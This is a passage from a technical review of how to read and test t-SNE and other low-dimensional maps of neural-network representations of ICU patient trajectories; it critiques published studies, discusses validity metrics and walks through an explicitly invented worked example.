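Here h̃ₜ is a candidate state calculated from the new measurements and the old state, zₜ is a list of weights between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies two lists number by number. Where the weight is 0.1, the new state is 10% candidate and 90% old state. The long short-term memory network (LSTM), another common type, also blends old and new information at every step. If the output layer comes directly after the hidden state, hₜ is the final-layer vector for hour t, and a 48-hour record gives 48 vectors. Researchers can pool the vectors of all patients and hours, run t-SNE once, and join each patient's points in time order.

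In *Dynamic Prediction of ICU Mortality Risk Using Domain Adaptation* (2019), Alves, Laender and colleagues used an LSTM to predict which intensive-care patients would die in hospital. Their data covered the first 48 hours of 4,000 stays, with 37 measurements such as heart rate and urine output. They built a separate network for each of four types of unit, trained it on patients from the other three types, and then adjusted it on patients from its own type. The table gives their results as AUC, the chance that the network assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. Guessing gives 0.5.

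| Unit | Patients | Died in hospital | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiac surgery | 874 | 4.9% | 0.885 |
| Coronary care | 577 | 14.0% | 0.848 |
| Medical | 1,481 | 18.6% | 0.782 |
| Surgical | 1,067 | 14.5% | 0.827 |

The average is 0.836 in their table but 0.832 in their text, and the four values support 0.836. The best competing method averaged 0.823.

For each unit, they made one t-SNE map of the raw measurements and one of the features the network learned, with risky regions in red. They call the maps of learned features "much more meaningful". But the colours show the network's own predictions, so they would form neat regions on these maps even if the predictions were wrong.

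Alves and colleagues also plotted patients' speed across the map and their distance from the centre of the deaths, with separate curves for those who died and those who survived. In the cardiac and coronary units, the curves for the two groups separated within hours of admission. Patients in the cardiac and surgical units moved much faster than those in the other two units.

The paper does not specify whether these speeds and distances come from the t-SNE maps or from the original vectors. It defines the "risk space" as the network's vectors together with its predictions, which suggests they come from the vectors, but it also uses the term for the t-SNE maps. The distances are all below about 0.2, whereas t-SNE maps of this many points usually span tens of units, which also suggests the vectors unless the researchers rescaled the maps.

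Even if the curves come from the vectors, the speeds of patients in different units can't be compared, because each unit has its own network. If a network's vectors were ten times smaller and its output weights ten times larger, it would make the same predictions, but its patients would appear to move at a tenth of the speed.

The distance curves have a different weakness if the centre of the deaths was calculated from the same patients whose distances were measured. About 43 cardiac patients died, so each contributes about 1/43 of the centre and pulls it slightly towards their own position. Even if death were unrelated to the vectors, the average squared distance to the centre would be about 5% smaller for the patients who died than for the survivors. With only nine deaths, roughly the number in one test group, it would be 20% smaller. Calculating the centre from training patients and measuring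 distances only for test patients would remove this bias.

### Why a path may not follow the illness

Alves and colleagues labelled every hour of a stay with the patient's final outcome, so the network learned to predict death from the data so far rather than to measure how ill the patient was at that hour. Its predictions can therefore change even when the patient's condition does not.

Suppose 10% of patients die, and a blood test at hour 12 is positive for 20% of them all. Of the patients who test positive, 40% die, compared with 2.5% of the rest. A good network gives every patient a 10% risk at hour 11. At hour 12, it raises the risk to 40% for those who test positive and lowers it to 2.5% for the others. On a map, the two groups would move apart as if some patients had deteriorated and the others had recovered, although only the hospital's information had changed. The AUC in the study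 rose as more hours of data became available, so some of the movement on the maps probably reflects this gain in information.

A patient's illness can also change while the risk stays the same. Alves and colleagues describe a patient in the medical unit who died. Treatment stabilised some measurements, then others got worse, and the predicted risk stayed high throughout. If a network keeps little information except risk, such a patient might hardly move on the map over two days, despite these changes.

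A smooth path is weak evidence of a gradual illness because consecutive vectors share most of their data. At hour 21, the network has received only one more hour of data than at hour 20. The GRU's memory alone can also make a path smooth, without any illness. In the GRU formula, if every weight in zₜ were 0.1 and the candidate states were pure noise, consecutive states would still have a correlation of 0.9, and states six hours apart would have a correlation of about 0.53.

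This shared data also affects t-SNE. Each hour of a 48-hour stay has 47 other hours from the same patient, which is more than a typical perplexity of 30 neighbours. If a patient's hours resemble one another more than they resemble other patients' hours, nearly all of each hour's affinity goes to hours from the same patient. The map then becomes a collection of separate strings, one per patient, and their positions relative to one another mean little. Researchers can check for this by counting how many of each point's nearest neighbours come from the same patient.

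Gaps in the records are another problem. Kim and Shin (2025), in *Temporal Dynamic Embedding for Irregularly Sampled Time Series*, used the full collection from which Alves and colleagues took their data. After they divided the records into hours, about 81% of the values were missing. Alves and colleagues filled gaps by copying measurements forwards or backwards in time. If a hospital first measures a substance at hour 30, copying backwards puts the result into the previous 29 hours. A doctor may have ordered that test because the patient was getting worse, so the early part of the path could contain a sign of the later decline. Kim and Shin warn that filling gaps from later observations leaks future information into hourly predictions. Copying backwards could also have helped to separate the curves for deaths and survivors so early.

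Copying values forwards uses no future data, but it makes a point's speed across the map depend on how often staff take measurements, because the copied values stay constant between tests and then jump. The four types of unit measured different things at different rates. For example, the cardiac unit measured carbon dioxide in arterial blood much more often than the others. Staff may also test the sickest patients most often, so a fast-moving point may reflect frequent testing as well as rapid change in the patient.

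### Speed, distance and direction on a t-SNE map

Speed on a t-SNE map has no fixed unit, because t-SNE adapts its bandwidths to the local density of the vectors. A patient whose vector moves by 1 through a crowded region may travel as far on the map as one whose vector moves by 10 through a sparse region. Speed also depends on the other patients in the dataset. If a hospital adds a thousand records of mild illness, the region of the map for mild illness expands, and patients who pass through it appear to move faster.

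Jumps between islands are even harder to interpret. Two patients may undergo equally large changes, but one moves to an adjacent island and the other crosses the whole map because of where t-SNE happened to place the islands. Because t-SNE can also split a continuous band of data, a patient who deteriorates steadily may appear to jump across a gap in a single hour.

Directions don't have a constant meaning either, even on one fixed map. A move to the right may accompany failing kidneys in one region and recovering lungs in another. An arrow from a patient towards the points of patients who died is therefore not a forecast of death, and the remaining distance doesn't measure the time left.

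These problems get worse if researchers make a separate map for each hour. A line between a patient's positions on consecutive maps then reflects both the patient's movement and the rearrangement of islands between runs. Putting vectors from the cardiac and medical networks into one t-SNE run would not make them comparable, because the 70 numbers in one network's vectors need not represent the same things as the 70 in the other's.

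### One joint map or a linear view

The usual remedy is to map all patients and hours together, using representations from one frozen network. Differences between a patient's points then come from differences between the vectors or from distortions in that one map, not from a change of map. The speed and direction of a patient's movement across the map still have no fixed unit.

A joint map is also awkward to use at the bedside. The position of hour 5 depends on every point in the run, including the patient's later hours, which had not been recorded at that time. When hour 49 arrives, the researchers have to either rerun t-SNE and risk moving the whole path, or place the new point on the old map, which can introduce errors.

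A linear view avoids most of these difficulties. It calculates each position as

yₜ = Ahₜ

where A is a fixed table of weights with two rows. A movement on the plot is then

yₜ₊₁ − yₜ = A(hₜ₊₁ − hₜ)

so the same change in the vector always produces the same arrow, wherever the patient starts. A change twice as large produces an arrow twice as long. New hours and new patients can join the plot without moving anyone else.

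Researchers can choose A using PCA or the output layer's weights. If the network calculates its risk score as w · h + b, they can use w for the horizontal axis, so that horizontal movement equals the change in the risk score. For the vertical axis, they can use the direction at right angles to w along which patients vary most, which helps to show how patients with the same risk differ.

However, a linear view with two axes may hide most of a patient's movement. If a change in a 70-number vector is equally likely to point in any direction, a two-dimensional view shows on average only 2/70, or about 3%, of its squared length. Real changes are usually concentrated in fewer directions, but a patient who seems to stand still may be moving in a direction the plot leaves out. Researchers can report the share of movement that the view shows, or use a tour, an animated series of linear views like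 the one Hoyt and Owen applied to image networks. A linear view is safer for judging how far and in which direction one patient has moved, while t-SNE is better at showing which patients have similar records in many respects at once.

### Other ways to draw paths

Some researchers have replaced t-SNE with methods that preserve other properties of the vectors, and some have changed how they train the network so that patients' paths are easier to interpret.

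In *DeepAISE*, Shashikumar, Josef and colleagues (2019) trained a GRU network to predict sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Every hour, the network used 65 measurements and background facts to predict whether sepsis would begin soon, with an AUC of 0.90 for predictions four hours ahead. They used a spectral method to reduce the 100 numbers in the network's last layer to three, then plotted one point per patient per hour, coloured by predicted risk.

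Spectral methods in general link similar points and look for coordinates that make

Σᵢⱼ wᵢⱼ ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²

small, where wᵢⱼ is the similarity of points i and j, under a constraint that stops all the points from collapsing into one. The formula has no repulsion to tear a continuous band apart. The solution also does not normally depend on starting positions, apart from flips and rotations. A spectral plot can therefore preserve the overall shape of a band better than t-SNE, though it does not preserve distances between vectors.

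The evidence for the paths themselves comes from two patients with sepsis. Shashikumar and colleagues say that the two paths began in different places and ended similarly, and suggest that paths may help to distinguish types of infection. Two examples cannot establish this, and the paper describes the patients inconsistently. In the text, patient 2 had bleeding around the brain and patient 1 already had pneumonia on admission. In the caption, patient 1 had the bleeding and patient 2 began treatment for pneumonia on the fifth day.

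In *Learning meaningful latent space representations for patient risk stratification*, Hernandez, Stiff and colleagues (2023) used an autoencoder that preserves distances to map data from 12,884 children in Vietnam. The children had fevers that could have been dengue, a viral disease that occasionally causes life-threatening shock, and laboratory tests confirmed dengue in about a third of them. The autoencoder compressed five facts about each child on each day (age, weight, temperature, platelet count and the share of blood made up of red cells) into two numbers, which served directly as map coordinates.

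The researchers compared 1,728 versions by how well they preserved distances and how compactly they grouped the children who went into shock. The table shows the correlation between original and map distances, and the area the shock cases occupy as a share of the area all cases occupy.

| Method | Correlation of distances | Area of shock cases |
|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.916 | 0.814 |
| Simplest autoencoder, ReLU version | 0.940 | 0.695 |
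| Chosen autoencoder | 0.840 | 0.321 |
| Most complex autoencoder shown | 0.635 | 0.104 |

They rejected the most complex version because it packed the points too densely to show paths and distorted the distances. The version they chose is a compromise, and PCA would have preserved distances better. Still, movement on this map reflects changes in the measurements much more clearly than movement on a t-SNE map does, and the encoder can place a new day without moving those already on the map. It also processes each day without data from earlier days, so consecutive days do not resemble each other merely because they share that data.

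Hernandez and colleagues report that most children started in the region of severe disease and moved towards the mild region as treatment helped them. The autoencoder never received outcome labels, so they cannot have produced this movement. But the dataset has only 19,516 complete days, an average of 1.5 per child, so many children cannot have had a path. Because age and weight hardly change during a hospital stay, the paths are mainly a summary of three measurements that doctors could also plot separately. The researchers call the method descriptive and do not use it to predict a child's next position.

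t-SNE has no information about the order of a patient's points. *Temporal Supervised Contrastive Learning for Modeling Patient Risk Progression* (Noroozizadeh, Weiss and Chen, 2023) describes a method, Temporal-SCL, that uses this order in training. It brings together vectors from patients who have both the same outcome and similar measurements. A second network predicts each vector from the patient's earlier ones, and a penalty on its errors encourages smooth paths, with consecutive steps close together. Because the training encourages this smoothness, a smooth path is not evidence that a disease develops gradually.

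Their best evidence comes from artificial patients whose true paths they knew. Each of the 800 patients followed one of four three-step paths, which together covered ten positions. The researchers trained each method to predict one of two outcomes, then checked whether its vectors formed ten clusters in the right places. They repeated the experiment ten times. The last column shows how accurately a classifier could identify the true position from the vector.

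| Method | AUC for the outcome | Silhouette score of the ten positions | Accuracy for the true position |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.95 | 0.09 | 60% |
| Transformer | 0.95 | 0.11 | 67% |
| Temporal-SCL without matching on measurements | 0.95 | 0.55 | 56% |
| Full Temporal-SCL | 0.95 | 0.98 | 100% |

All four methods predicted the outcome equally well, but only the full Temporal-SCL recovered the true positions. A high AUC, such as the one for the cardiac unit, therefore does not guarantee that a network's paths are correct. The artificial data formed ten compact groups on a circle, and real patients are unlikely to be so easy to sort. For real patients, Noroozizadeh and colleagues show clusters of single time steps and leave whole paths to future work.

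In *TrajSurv*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether patients' paths follow the severity of their illness, using 20,258 hospital admissions from the American database MIMIC-III. They measured severity with SOFA, a score from 0 to 24 for the failure of six organ systems. At each hour, they correlated the distances between patients' vectors with the differences in their SOFA scores.

When they trained the network only to predict survival from its last vector, the correlation was fairly high at the end of the 36 hours but much lower in the middle, so the end of a path can be meaningful even if the earlier part is not. They then added a training objective that brings together moments with similar SOFA scores and similar trends, which raised the correlation in the middle. Some of this improvement was to be expected, because SOFA was now a training target. The correlation with the trend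 in SOFA rose only slightly.

TrajSurv also gives movement a clearer meaning. It describes the hidden state z with the equation

dz/dt = f(z) dX/dt

where X contains the measurements and f(z) is a table of numbers that the network learns. Each column of f(z) gives the direction and distance that the state moves when one measurement changes by one unit. Creatinine and urea nitrogen, which both rise when the kidneys fail, moved the state in similar directions. But X also includes the time, so the state can move while every measurement stays the same. Zeng and colleagues warn that a distance between two moments may reflect such drift instead of a real change in the patient.

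They therefore divided the test patients into four groups by comparing their whole paths, using a method that stretches or compresses time to find the best match. Patients who began severely ill and improved quickly survived most often, those who remained severely ill least often, and the two groups with milder illness were in between. This is better evidence than a few selected examples, but the network had learned to predict survival, so some difference between the groups was likely.

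**PHATE** turns the similarities between neighbouring points into the probabilities of a random walk and runs the walk for several steps. It treats two points as close if walks from them tend to reach the same places, then arranges the points on the map to reproduce these relations, including those between distant points. PHATE can therefore preserve long branches and gradual transitions that t-SNE might break up.

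*Deep learning unlocks the true potential of organ donation after circulatory death* (Sun, De Brouwer and colleagues, 2025) uses PHATE to map 3,238 patients who died after staff removed their breathing tubes. The network predicted how soon death would follow, which determines whether surgeons can use the organs. Each patient has only one point, which summarizes the whole record up to when the tube was removed, so the map contains no paths, although the researchers write that its clusters and continuous transitions reveal the "underlying dynamics of circulatory death". The network updated its hidden state at every observation, so the researchers could have saved and mapped those states too.

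Researchers can also track patients' movement without measuring it on a map. In *Dynamic Outcomes-Based Clustering of Disease Trajectory in Mechanically Ventilated Patients*, Rocheteau, Bica and colleagues divided the hourly vectors of ventilated patients into five clusters, using distances between the vectors themselves. They then calculated how often patients moved from each cluster to every other cluster, to death or to discharge, and used t-SNE only to display the result.

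Mortality ranged from 1.9% to 72.0%, depending on the cluster in which patients spent most of their time. Patients usually stayed in the same cluster from one hour to the next, as expected given that the data for consecutive hours overlap. The most common moves were from the cluster with the highest mortality to one with severe but less acute illness, and from there to a cluster with low mortality but long stays. A move to a cluster where 26% of patients died has a definite meaning, unlike a move of three units to the left on the map. However, a very small change in the vector can move a patient near a boundary into a different cluster.

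### Testing whether paths carry information

One test is to shuffle the hours within each patient's record before giving it to the frozen network. The researcher shuffles the original measurements, fills the gaps again and draws the new paths. Shuffling the finished vectors would be too easy a test for a recurrent network, because it would remove the smoothness that comes from the network's memory. A simple measure for comparing real and shuffled paths, calculated from the vectors, is

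directness = (distance from start to end) / (total distance travelled)

which is 1 for a straight path and close to 0 for one that wanders and returns. If the shuffled records produce equally direct paths, the network's memory is enough to explain their shape. A difference is less conclusive, since a shuffled record may contain impossible sequences, such as recovery before treatment, to which the network may respond oddly.

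It also helps to feed the network a patient's first hour of measurements 48 times in a row. The resulting path shows how far the vector drifts when the measurements do not change. If real patients move little further than this, most of their movement comes from the network having processed more hours of input.

Patients from another hospital are a harder test, because that hospital may use different equipment and take measurements differently. The researcher keeps the network and the map fixed, and checks whether the same movements precede the same events. For example, if 30% of the first hospital's patients who enter a certain region of the map develop kidney failure within a day, the figure at the second hospital should be similar.

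The studies above tested at most their networks' predictions across hospitals, not whether the paths kept their meaning. Shashikumar and colleagues trained a new version of their network for the second hospital. Sun and colleagues tested theirs on 1,908 patients from six other hospitals, where it predicted with 95.4% accuracy whether a patient would die within an hour. Zeng and colleagues applied their network, trained on MIMIC-III, to another database, where it put 76% of comparable pairs of patients in the right order of survival, compared with 82% for a network trained on that database.

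The most useful test for doctors is whether a path predicts later events better than the current risk score does. Suppose two patients both have a risk of 20%, but one has risen from 5% and the other has fallen from 50%. A researcher can fit two models to the same training patients:

log-odds of the event = a + b·rₜ

log-odds of the event = a + b·rₜ + c·rₜ₋₆ + d·sₜ

Here rₜ is the current risk score, rₜ₋₆ is the score six hours earlier, and sₜ is a property of the path, such as its recent speed. If the second model predicts no better on held-out patients, the path adds nothing to the prediction of that event. Including the earlier score separates the predictive value of the path from that of a simple graph of risk over time.

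How useful the path is also depends on the event being predicted. A recurrent network has already used the whole history to calculate a patient's current risk of death, so if it has done so perfectly, the path cannot improve that prediction. The path might still help to predict something the network was not trained on, such as kidney failure or the need for a ventilator. Any gain may be modest, because in earlier research cited by Zeng and colleagues, average and peak SOFA scores predicted survival in intensive care better than changes in the score did.

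## How to test a map against the original vectors

Researchers who make a t-SNE map still have the original vectors, so they can check most of what the map seems to show. Some measures compare the map with the vectors, but measures that use only the vectors are better for testing claims about the network rather than the map.

### Comparing the map with the vectors

The simplest measure is the share of nearest neighbours that the map preserves. For each point i, let Aᵢ be its k nearest neighbours among the vectors and Bᵢ its k nearest neighbours on the map. The score is the average over all points of

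|Aᵢ ∩ Bᵢ| / k

where the numerator counts the neighbours on both lists. Chatzimparmpas, Martins and Kerren (2020), in *t-viSNE*, divide instead by the number of points on either list, which gives lower values. If two lists of ten have six points in common, the score is 60% by the formula above and 43% by theirs.

A random layout of n points preserves about k/(n − 1) of each point's k nearest neighbours. For 600 points, that is 1.7% with k = 10 but 50% with k = 300, so a score is hard to interpret unless the paper gives both k and n. The measure also treats all errors alike, so with k = 10, a false neighbour that was really the 11th nearest counts as much as one from the far side of the data.

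Trustworthiness takes the size of each error into account:

T = 1 − [2 / (nk(2n − 3k − 1))] Σᵢ Σⱼ (rᵢⱼ − k)

The inner sum covers only the false neighbours of point i, which are among its k nearest points on the map but not among its k nearest by the original vectors. The rank rᵢⱼ is 1 for the vector nearest to i, 2 for the next, and so on. Trustworthiness is low when the map puts points with distant vectors close together. Continuity uses the same formula with the map and the vectors swapped, so it is low when the map separates true neighbours.

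Both scores run from 0 to 1 when k is less than half of n, but a random layout gets about 0.5. A map can also score high without preserving any nearest neighbours. Suppose a map of 10,000 points loses all ten nearest neighbours of every point, and the false neighbours that replace them rank 100th on average. Its trustworthiness is still 0.99.

You can also correlate the distances between all pairs of vectors with the distances between the same pairs on the map. A Shepard diagram plots one set of distances against the other. With ten equally large classes, about 90% of the pairs come from different classes, so the correlation mostly reflects the broad layout. t-SNE is not designed to preserve long distances, so a low correlation does not undermine a claim about close neighbours, though it seriously weakens a claim that one class is more similar to a second class than to a third.

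None of these measures can detect the impostor datasets of Bergam and colleagues. Neighbours keep their order in these datasets, so the share of neighbours preserved, trustworthiness, continuity and the rank correlation of distances all stay the same. A map could score well on all of them and still make a weak group look strong.

### Measuring the vectors without a map

The silhouette score can reveal this exaggeration if researchers calculate it from the original vectors. For one point, it is

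s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is the average distance to the rest of its own group and b is the average distance to the nearest other group. If a is 8 and b is 10, the score is 0.2. If every squared distance then grows by 1,000, a and b become about 32.6 and 33.2 and the score falls to about 0.02, while the t-SNE map stays the same.

A low score does not prove that there is no structure, because a long curved band or a lot of independent noise can also produce one. Classes often do not match clusters, and Jeon, Kuo and colleagues (2024) warn in *Classes are Not Clusters* that label-based scores are then unreliable, since a map that separates the classes neatly may be less faithful than one that does not.

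Distortion can also raise scores that use labels. In *Limitations of cell embedding metrics assessed using drifting islands*, Wang, Leskovec and Regev (2025) trained a small network that scored better on current metrics than all the leading methods for representing single cells, but distorted the biological structure. Training a classifier similarly pushes its classes apart, so labels not used in training make a better test.

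To find out whether the vectors contain information about a class, researchers can freeze the network and fit a new classifier to its vectors. A linear classifier looks for flat boundaries, as the output layer does, while a nearest-neighbour classifier relies on distances, as t-SNE does. Together they help to explain a map:

| Linear classifier | Nearest-neighbour classifier | Likely explanation |
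|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Accurate | If the classes mix on the map, t-SNE probably lost the separation |
| Accurate | Inaccurate | The class information lies in a few directions that contribute little to distances |
| Inaccurate | Accurate | The classes form several groups or have curved boundaries |
| Inaccurate | Inaccurate | The vectors contain little usable information, or there are too few examples |

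Researchers should fit and test these classifiers on separate patients, because with enough dimensions a linear classifier can fit even random labels. Neither set should include patients used to train the network if their vectors may have collapsed. High accuracy shows only that the vectors contain the information.

### Tools that mark unreliable points

An average score can hide a badly distorted region, so several tools assess each point separately.

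t-viSNE is an interactive program that displays information t-SNE normally discards. It colours each point by the density of its original neighbourhood, which it calculates from the bandwidth σᵢ. The size of the point represents its remaining cost, which is its own share of the t-SNE objective.

Chatzimparmpas and colleagues tried the program on the medical records of 768 women, 268 of whom had diabetes. One small area of the map had a high remaining t-SNE loss and preserved neighbours less well than the map as a whole. Elsewhere, a cluster that looked very compact on the map had a low density in the original data.

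In a user study, 28 people explored a map of 699 breast tumours, half with t-viSNE and half with Google's Embedding Projector. The malignant tumours looked more tightly grouped on the map, although the benign ones were more alike in the data. Most t-viSNE users recognised this, while the most common answer among Embedding Projector users was that the malignant tumours were more alike. The comparison favours t-viSNE because the tasks matched the problems it was designed to address. The cost that remains after t-SNE's optimisation also doesn't measure anything that its affinities leave out.

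**scDEED** compares each point with what would happen by chance. *Statistical method scDEED for detecting dubious 2D single-cell embeddings* (Xia, Lee and Li, 2024) gives each cell a reliability score, which is the correlation between two lists of its distances to other cells on the map. The first list covers the half of all cells nearest to it in the original data, in order of distance. The second covers the half nearest to it on the map.

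To find out what scores chance would produce, they shuffle each gene's values among the cells, make a new map and repeat the calculation. They call a real cell "dubious" if its score is in the range of the lowest 5% of the shuffled scores, and "trustworthy" if it is in the range of the highest 5%. With final-layer vectors, a researcher could shuffle each component's values among the patients.

Xia and colleagues applied scDEED to published maps of 24,985 cells from *Hydra*, a small freshwater animal, and 62,167 human immune cells used in cancer treatment. They then chose the perplexity that gave the fewest dubious cells.

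| Data | Perplexity | Dubious cells | Trustworthy cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Hydra*, published map | 40 | 4.77% | 92.84% |
| *Hydra*, chosen by scDEED | 230 | 0.51% | 99.1% |
| Immune cells, published map | 30 | 1.81% | 83.99% |

In the published *Hydra* map, one type of neuron formed two separate clusters, and scDEED marked one of them as dubious. Gene activity in the two was almost indistinguishable, and the clusters merged at a perplexity of 230. The similar gene activity is convincing evidence that the split was false, because it was measured independently of the map.

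The new map also merged five neuron subtypes into one cloud. Xia and colleagues consider this reasonable because average purity fell only from 0.768 to 0.744, but a researcher interested in those subtypes might prefer the old map. The term "trustworthy" also overstates the result, since a cell only has to score better than it would with random neighbours. Because each score covers half of all the cells, errors among the closest few hardly affect it.

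**Map continuity** describes how a point moves when its vector changes. Liu, Ma and Zhong (2024), in *Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods*, freeze every other point and look for the best position for the changed vector. If the vector moves steadily from one group to another, the point may stay in the first group's island and then jump to the second's. A scan halfway between two classes can therefore appear well inside one of them, which makes the classes look more distinct than they are. Smaller jumps within a group can create false clusters, especially at low perplexities.

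Liu and colleagues give each point two scores. The perturbation score measures how far the point moves after a moderate change in its vector. The singularity score is high if t-SNE's cost is almost flat in some direction around the point, so even a tiny change could move it far. In one experiment, they mapped a network's vectors for CIFAR-10 images together with photographs of textures, which the network had not learned to classify. Some textures landed inside the clusters of animals and vehicles, and the perturbation score helped identify them. On single-cell data, they used the singularity score to help choose the perplexity. Both scores measure sensitivity, so a point in the wrong place may still get a good score if its position is stable.

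A simpler check is to repeat the map with different random seeds. *Unravelling population structure heterogeneity within the genome of the malaria vector* describes 30 maps of mosquito genes made this way. For each gene, the researchers counted how many different genes appeared among its five nearest neighbours across all the maps. The count is 5 if the neighbours never change and 150 if every map gives five new ones. A low count shows that the neighbours are reproducible, but they may still be wrong.

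### How faithful a map can be

A map of high-dimensional data should not be expected to preserve every neighbour. If a map on a plane must place all neighbours closer together than some distance r and all other pairs at least r apart, a point can have at most five neighbours that are not neighbours of one another. Such a map cannot correctly place a patient who resembles six others if those six have different, unrelated complications and do not resemble one another.

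Snoeck, Bergam and Verma (2025), in *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization*, proved much more general limits, which apply to every method. They treat the data as a network that links neighbours. For almost all networks of n points, the number of dimensions required grows at least in proportion to log n, even if the map can use an unusual geometry. In ordinary flat space, separating all neighbouring pairs from all other pairs requires a number of dimensions proportional to n. The problem usually remains even when the data form clear clusters.

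These results apply only weakly to an individual t-SNE map. In most of the networks they cover, about half of all pairs are neighbours, whereas a point on a t-SNE map has a few dozen neighbours among thousands of points. Snoeck and colleagues also have a formula for networks with few links, but for 10,000 points with 30 neighbours each, it gives a minimum of only about 1.6 dimensions, which does not rule out a perfect two-dimensional map. The theorems also concern local neighbours rather than whole clusters, and a single misplaced pair counts as failure. They are a good reason not to demand a score of 100%, but a researcher cannot use them to work out how many errors a particular map contains.

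Many errors come from using a map for the wrong task. In *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*, Jeon, Park and colleagues (2026) reviewed 136 papers on visual analysis, of which 75 used t-SNE and 31 used UMAP. They consider both methods suitable for finding neighbours, clusters and outliers, but not for comparing distances, densities or the degree of separation between classes. Researchers often used them for these comparisons even after well-known warnings had appeared. In more than 40% of the papers, they gave no reason for choosing their method.

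Interviews with 12 practitioners suggest why. Five had trouble choosing a final map because the results varied so much with the settings, and three used UMAP partly because they thought reviewers might criticise an alternative. The review's classification is rather coarse because it ignores each method's settings. Its conclusion about outliers also conflicts with the finding by Bergam and colleagues that t-SNE can hide extreme outliers, so researchers should look for these in the original vectors.

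De Bodt and colleagues defend maps as a tool for exploration. A map can reveal duplicated samples or wrong labels that nobody thought to look for, and it lets readers inspect data they would probably never download. They also point out that clustering algorithms may distort data more than maps do, yet attract less criticism. But they regard a pattern on a map as a hypothesis that needs a separate test. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) found that researchers frequently used such plots both to explore data and to confirm conclusions, in ways that could lead to bias.

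### A worked example from intensive care

The following example is invented, including all its numbers. A hospital trains a recurrent network to predict death from the first 48 hours of 3,000 intensive-care stays. The network produces a final-layer vector of 64 numbers for each hour, or 144,000 vectors in total. None of the patients has needed dialysis or a ventilator by hour 48. On a map of the validation patients, the researchers notice two islands, A and B, and test them as follows:

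1. State the claims. Before looking at any test patients, the researchers write down that each island is a group among the vectors and that training produced it. They predict that patients in A will be more likely than others to start dialysis in the next five days, and that patients in B will be more likely to need a ventilator.
2. Split by patient. The training set has 1,800 patients, and the validation and test sets have 600 each. All 48 hours of a patient's record stay in the same set. Each map uses only the vector from hour 48, because several hours from one patient would be one another's neighbours.
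3. Fix the settings by rule. With 600 points and an exaggeration factor of 12, the t-SNE learning rate is 600/12 = 50. The main perplexity is 30.
4. Repeat the validation map. The researchers use perplexities of 10, 30 and 50, each with one PCA start and nine random starts. At least 27 of the 30 maps must show the island as a single cluster, according to a clustering rule chosen in advance.
5. Prepare the controls. One is an untrained copy of the network with random weights. The other is 10,000 random shuffles of the group labels among the test patients.
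6. Measure in the original space. A test patient belongs to group A if most of the 15 nearest validation vectors come from island A, and likewise for B. The group's silhouette score must be at least 0.15 higher than the same patients get with the untrained network. A small gain would not count, because the trained vectors determine who belongs to the group.
7. Confirm with something the network never saw. Dialysis and ventilation after hour 48 were neither inputs nor training labels.

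| Invented result | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Maps with a single island | 29 of 30 | 11 of 30 |
| Silhouette score, trained network | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| Silhouette score, untrained network | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Later event in the group | 21 of 70 (30%) | 13 of 60 (22%) |
| Later event in other test patients | 32 of 530 (6%) | 103 of 540 (19%) |
| Shuffles with at least as large an excess | 0 of 10,000 | about 3,800 of 10,000 |

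Group A passes, but it might still contain only the sickest patients, who are more likely to need any kind of treatment. The researchers therefore compare it with 70 other test patients with similar predicted risks of death. Eight of them (11%) started dialysis, compared with 30% in group A, so the group reflects more than overall risk. This comparison doesn't show whether the group exists at other hospitals.

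Group B fails every test. The researchers check the records and find that 48 of its 60 patients came from a ward that measured blood oxygen every six hours instead of every hour. The island probably reflects how staff collected the data rather than a new type of lung disease.

A claim about how patients move would need several hours per patient, as well as the shuffled-hour test for patient paths.

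### What to report beside the map

Published papers often leave out information readers need to judge a map. Jeon and colleagues found that nearly all the studies they examined omitted settings such as perplexity and the random seed. *Are We Closing the Loop Yet?* (2023), a review of visualisation tools for machine learning, found that papers varied considerably in how fully they specified methods such as t-SNE.

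A paper should name the exact layer and say which examples the map shows, how the researchers selected them and whether the network trained on them. If patients appear more than once, readers need the number of patients as well as the number of points. They also need to know whether the colours show true labels or the network's predictions.

A paper should report the software version, any PCA step before t-SNE, the perplexity, the t-SNE learning rate, the exaggeration, the number of iterations, the starting positions and the seed. It should also state how many maps the researchers made and how they chose the one in the figure.

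At least one measurement from the original vectors should appear beside the map, with a baseline for comparison. For the invented hospital, the caption could read:

"This map shows the final-layer vectors of 600 validation patients at hour 48, with one point per patient. It uses a perplexity of 30 and a PCA start. Island A appeared in 29 of 30 maps. Among 600 separate test patients, group A had a silhouette score of 0.31 (compared with 0.04 for an untrained network), and 30% of its members later started dialysis, compared with 6% of other patients."

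The text should also report that island B failed the test. Otherwise, readers cannot tell whether the researchers tested only island A or chose it as the best of twenty.
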